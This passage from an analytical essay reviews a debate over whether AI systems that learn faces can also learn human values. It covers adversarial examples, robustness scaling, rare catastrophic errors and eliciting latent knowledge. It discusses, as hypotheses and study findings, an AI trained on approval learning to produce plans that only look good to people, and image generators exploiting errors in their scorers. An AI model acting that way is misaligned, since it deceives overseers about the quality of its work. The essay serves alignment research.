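How bad the tradeoff is depends on the task. Typical plans are good enough for tidying a house, but they may not be for inventing a new technology. In that case, we would have to choose between quality and safety.

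### 5. Knowing what people value is different from being moved by it

Some commenters thought the comparison was irrelevant. They argued that an AI capable enough to be dangerous will understand faces and human values, just as it will understand engineering. The danger, in their view, is that it won't care about those values. Others replied that when Yudkowsky wrote his main essays, it was far from obvious that a machine could learn human values before it became dangerous, and that he had treated learning them as part of the problem.

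The old texts support both sides. In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", so learning the concept is central. A later commenter insists that his argument against Hibbard was about a machine that learned a shallow concept of smiling instead of happiness, and the smiley example reads that way. But Yudkowsky's remark that the AI *is* the code already separates what a machine might understand from what its reward system measures.

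A classifier has no goals, so its fooling images can't show whether an AI that understood kindness would be kind. Grace's evidence has the same limit, because a network that draws noses correctly isn't motivated by faces. The distinction between understanding a concept and caring about it also weakens Soares's example a little. If the problem is that an AI won't care about the right concept, that problem would remain even if the highest-scoring face looked perfectly human.

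### Rare errors and plans nobody can check

Ronny Fernandez, who had asked Soares for his opinion of Grace's essay, also discussed it with Erdil in a recorded conversation. Erdil said that good-looking samples were the wrong test. A face generator might produce a very unrealistic image once or twice in a million, but that hardly matters, because someone can throw the image away and improve the network. He contrasted this with decisions where one error could be catastrophic, a distinction he credits to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

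If errors are independent, an error rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance of at least one error in a million decisions. At one in a quadrillion, the chance falls to about one in a billion. These figures hold only if the decisions resemble the ones used to measure the error rate. Erdil gives the example of AlphaGo, which learned only to win at Go. It may therefore play moves that look pointless when it is far ahead, and it handles artificial positions badly because they never came up in training. He also says that a project by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, failed to reach very high reliability in stopping a language model from writing story continuations in which someone gets hurt.

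Fernandez found an error rate of one in a million quite encouraging. He had started from the view that most superintelligent systems would aim at a future with no value, so a system that is nearly always right would be a great improvement. Erdil expects AIs to mostly do what people want and occasionally make very damaging mistakes. He says he is less worried about AI than Grace is, though not because of her argument. The disagreement over one in a million is about how many high-stakes decisions AIs will make and whether people could recover from a bad one.

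They agreed on another difference between faces and values. People can settle whether a picture looks like a face by looking at it, but they can't reliably tell from a plan whether its results will be good. Fernandez compares this with guarding a diamond, where a camera may still show the diamond after a thief has taken it. An AI trained on people's approval could learn to produce plans that look good to them. Researchers call the problem of extracting what a network has learned in such cases "eliciting latent knowledge", and Fernandez concluded that this problem was the main obstacle, rather than the complexity of human values.

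This is the best reason not to generalise from faces to values, and faces themselves illustrate it. People can reliably tell whether a picture shows a face. But when Miller and colleagues asked whether the face belonged to a real person, people judged StyleGAN2's White faces to be human more often than real White faces. The pictures were just as clear, but whether a face belongs to a real person doesn't depend only on how the picture looks. Similarly, whether a plan is good usually depends on more than how the plan looks.

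### Can more computing power iron out the squiggles?

Yudkowsky gave a more technical version of his view in a 2018 comment on a summary of Christiano's research. Zack M. Davis quotes the exchange in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024). Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to learn the intended boundary with "weird squiggles", meaning inputs outside the training data on which the network doesn't behave as its builders intended. He doubted that, by the time people were building human-level AI, anyone would have a competitive method free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He also thought more computing power alone couldn't remove them. He would still have given Ian Goodfellow, whose work on adversarial examples is described above, a billion dollars if Goodfellow said he could use it well.

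Christiano thought the most likely explanation was that the networks lacked capacity. Labelling every slightly altered photograph correctly takes a larger network and more data than labelling most photographs correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite.

Later results fit Christiano's view fairly well on the question he was answering. Bartoldson and colleagues found that larger networks and more data steadily improved resistance, and they estimated that matching people would take an enormous but finite amount of computing. But that estimate covers small changes to photographs, while Yudkowsky was talking about any input a powerful intelligence could find. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues' robust networks still gave high confidence to some noise-like images, so Yudkowsky's prediction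 hasn't failed either.

Davis accepts Grace's point that machine learning makes "leaving one thing out" less likely. Image generators don't leave out nostrils, and language models put English adjectives in the right order although nobody programmed the rule. He still thinks a function that is right about nearly all ordinary actions would be unsafe for guiding an enormous search. So for him much depends on whether networks can become robust, and he is cautiously hopeful. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust digit network with large enough changes, the digits changed in ways people understand. For example, the attack removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Perturbations made with robust networks can also change what people see, which suggests to Davis that better methods may remove the squiggles.

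One commenter objected that adversarial training only treats symptoms. The training needs a list of permitted attacks, but a superintelligence trying to reshape the world could attempt anything. It also needs correct labels. Engineers label altered photographs by assuming that a slightly changed picture of a dog still shows a dog. Nobody has a similar rule for situations, where a small change may make a good situation bad. Asking people to label each case would be slow, and people may be fooled by adversarial examples of their own.

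These objections are hard to answer for the use Davis had in mind. Mądry's method depends on defining exactly which changes count as small, and "all plans a superintelligence might think of" has no such definition. Another commenter added that real categories can have jagged boundaries. A tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the company makes a profit, so even a perfect map of profitable plans might be full of squiggles. Someone replied that the boundary still exists and that the problem is the learning methods, but a jagged boundary would be harder to learn.

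The first objector also complained that networks rely too much on fine detail. Others answered that scale had largely changed this. When shape and texture conflict, the vision network ViT-22B classifies by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. It isn't clear whether size alone produced the improvement or researchers also worked towards it. The objector noted that the improvement came at least a decade after people first noticed adversarial examples, which would be too slow if the first very powerful AI systems had a comparable flaw in their values.

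The question is still open, and people still raise it. *Varieties of Doom* (November 2025) and a March 2026 post about Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude both link to Davis's essay. Salvatore and colleagues make the connection to AI alignment in the title of their 2026 paper, which calls the gap between human and network categories "exponential misalignment".

### Would an AI search for its own fooling images?

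All of this assumes that an AI would use its learned values as a score and look for whatever raises it most. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects this assumption and argues that alignment needn't depend on a grader that withstands a powerful search. A comment on Grace's essay takes the same position, using the example of someone who wants a good relationship. Their idea of a good relationship influences which plans appeal to them, but the person tries to improve the relationship itself. They don't search for whatever would most strongly activate that idea in their brain, and they wouldn't want to.

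Another commenter countered Soares by suggesting that nobody has yet found an agent that decides by maximising the activity of its own concepts. For each person, some image would probably activate the brain's face-detecting areas more strongly than any real face, but hardly anyone wants to spend their life looking at it. This is a good objection to the view that a mind is a planner attached to a classifier.

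In a related argument elsewhere in her essay, Grace doubts that economic pressure favours systems that pursue a goal by every available means. A system built from a huge number of "if this, then do that" rules could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to those who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If AI systems follow rules in this way, the score's highest point matters much less.

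Turner's position has two difficulties. First, a search for high scores can happen even if the AI isn't pursuing them. The image generators that Hong and colleagues tuned weren't pursuing high scores, yet training changed them until their pictures exploited errors in the scorers. Second, an AI that drafts a thousand plans and carries out the one its values rate highest is running best-of-*n* selection, whether or not it is called a maximiser. If its values also shape which plans it thinks of, as a person's do, few of those plans will exploit errors in its values. If it generates plans freely and judges them afterwards, the reliability of its judgement matters again. Face classifiers don't make plans, so they can't show which design future systems will have.
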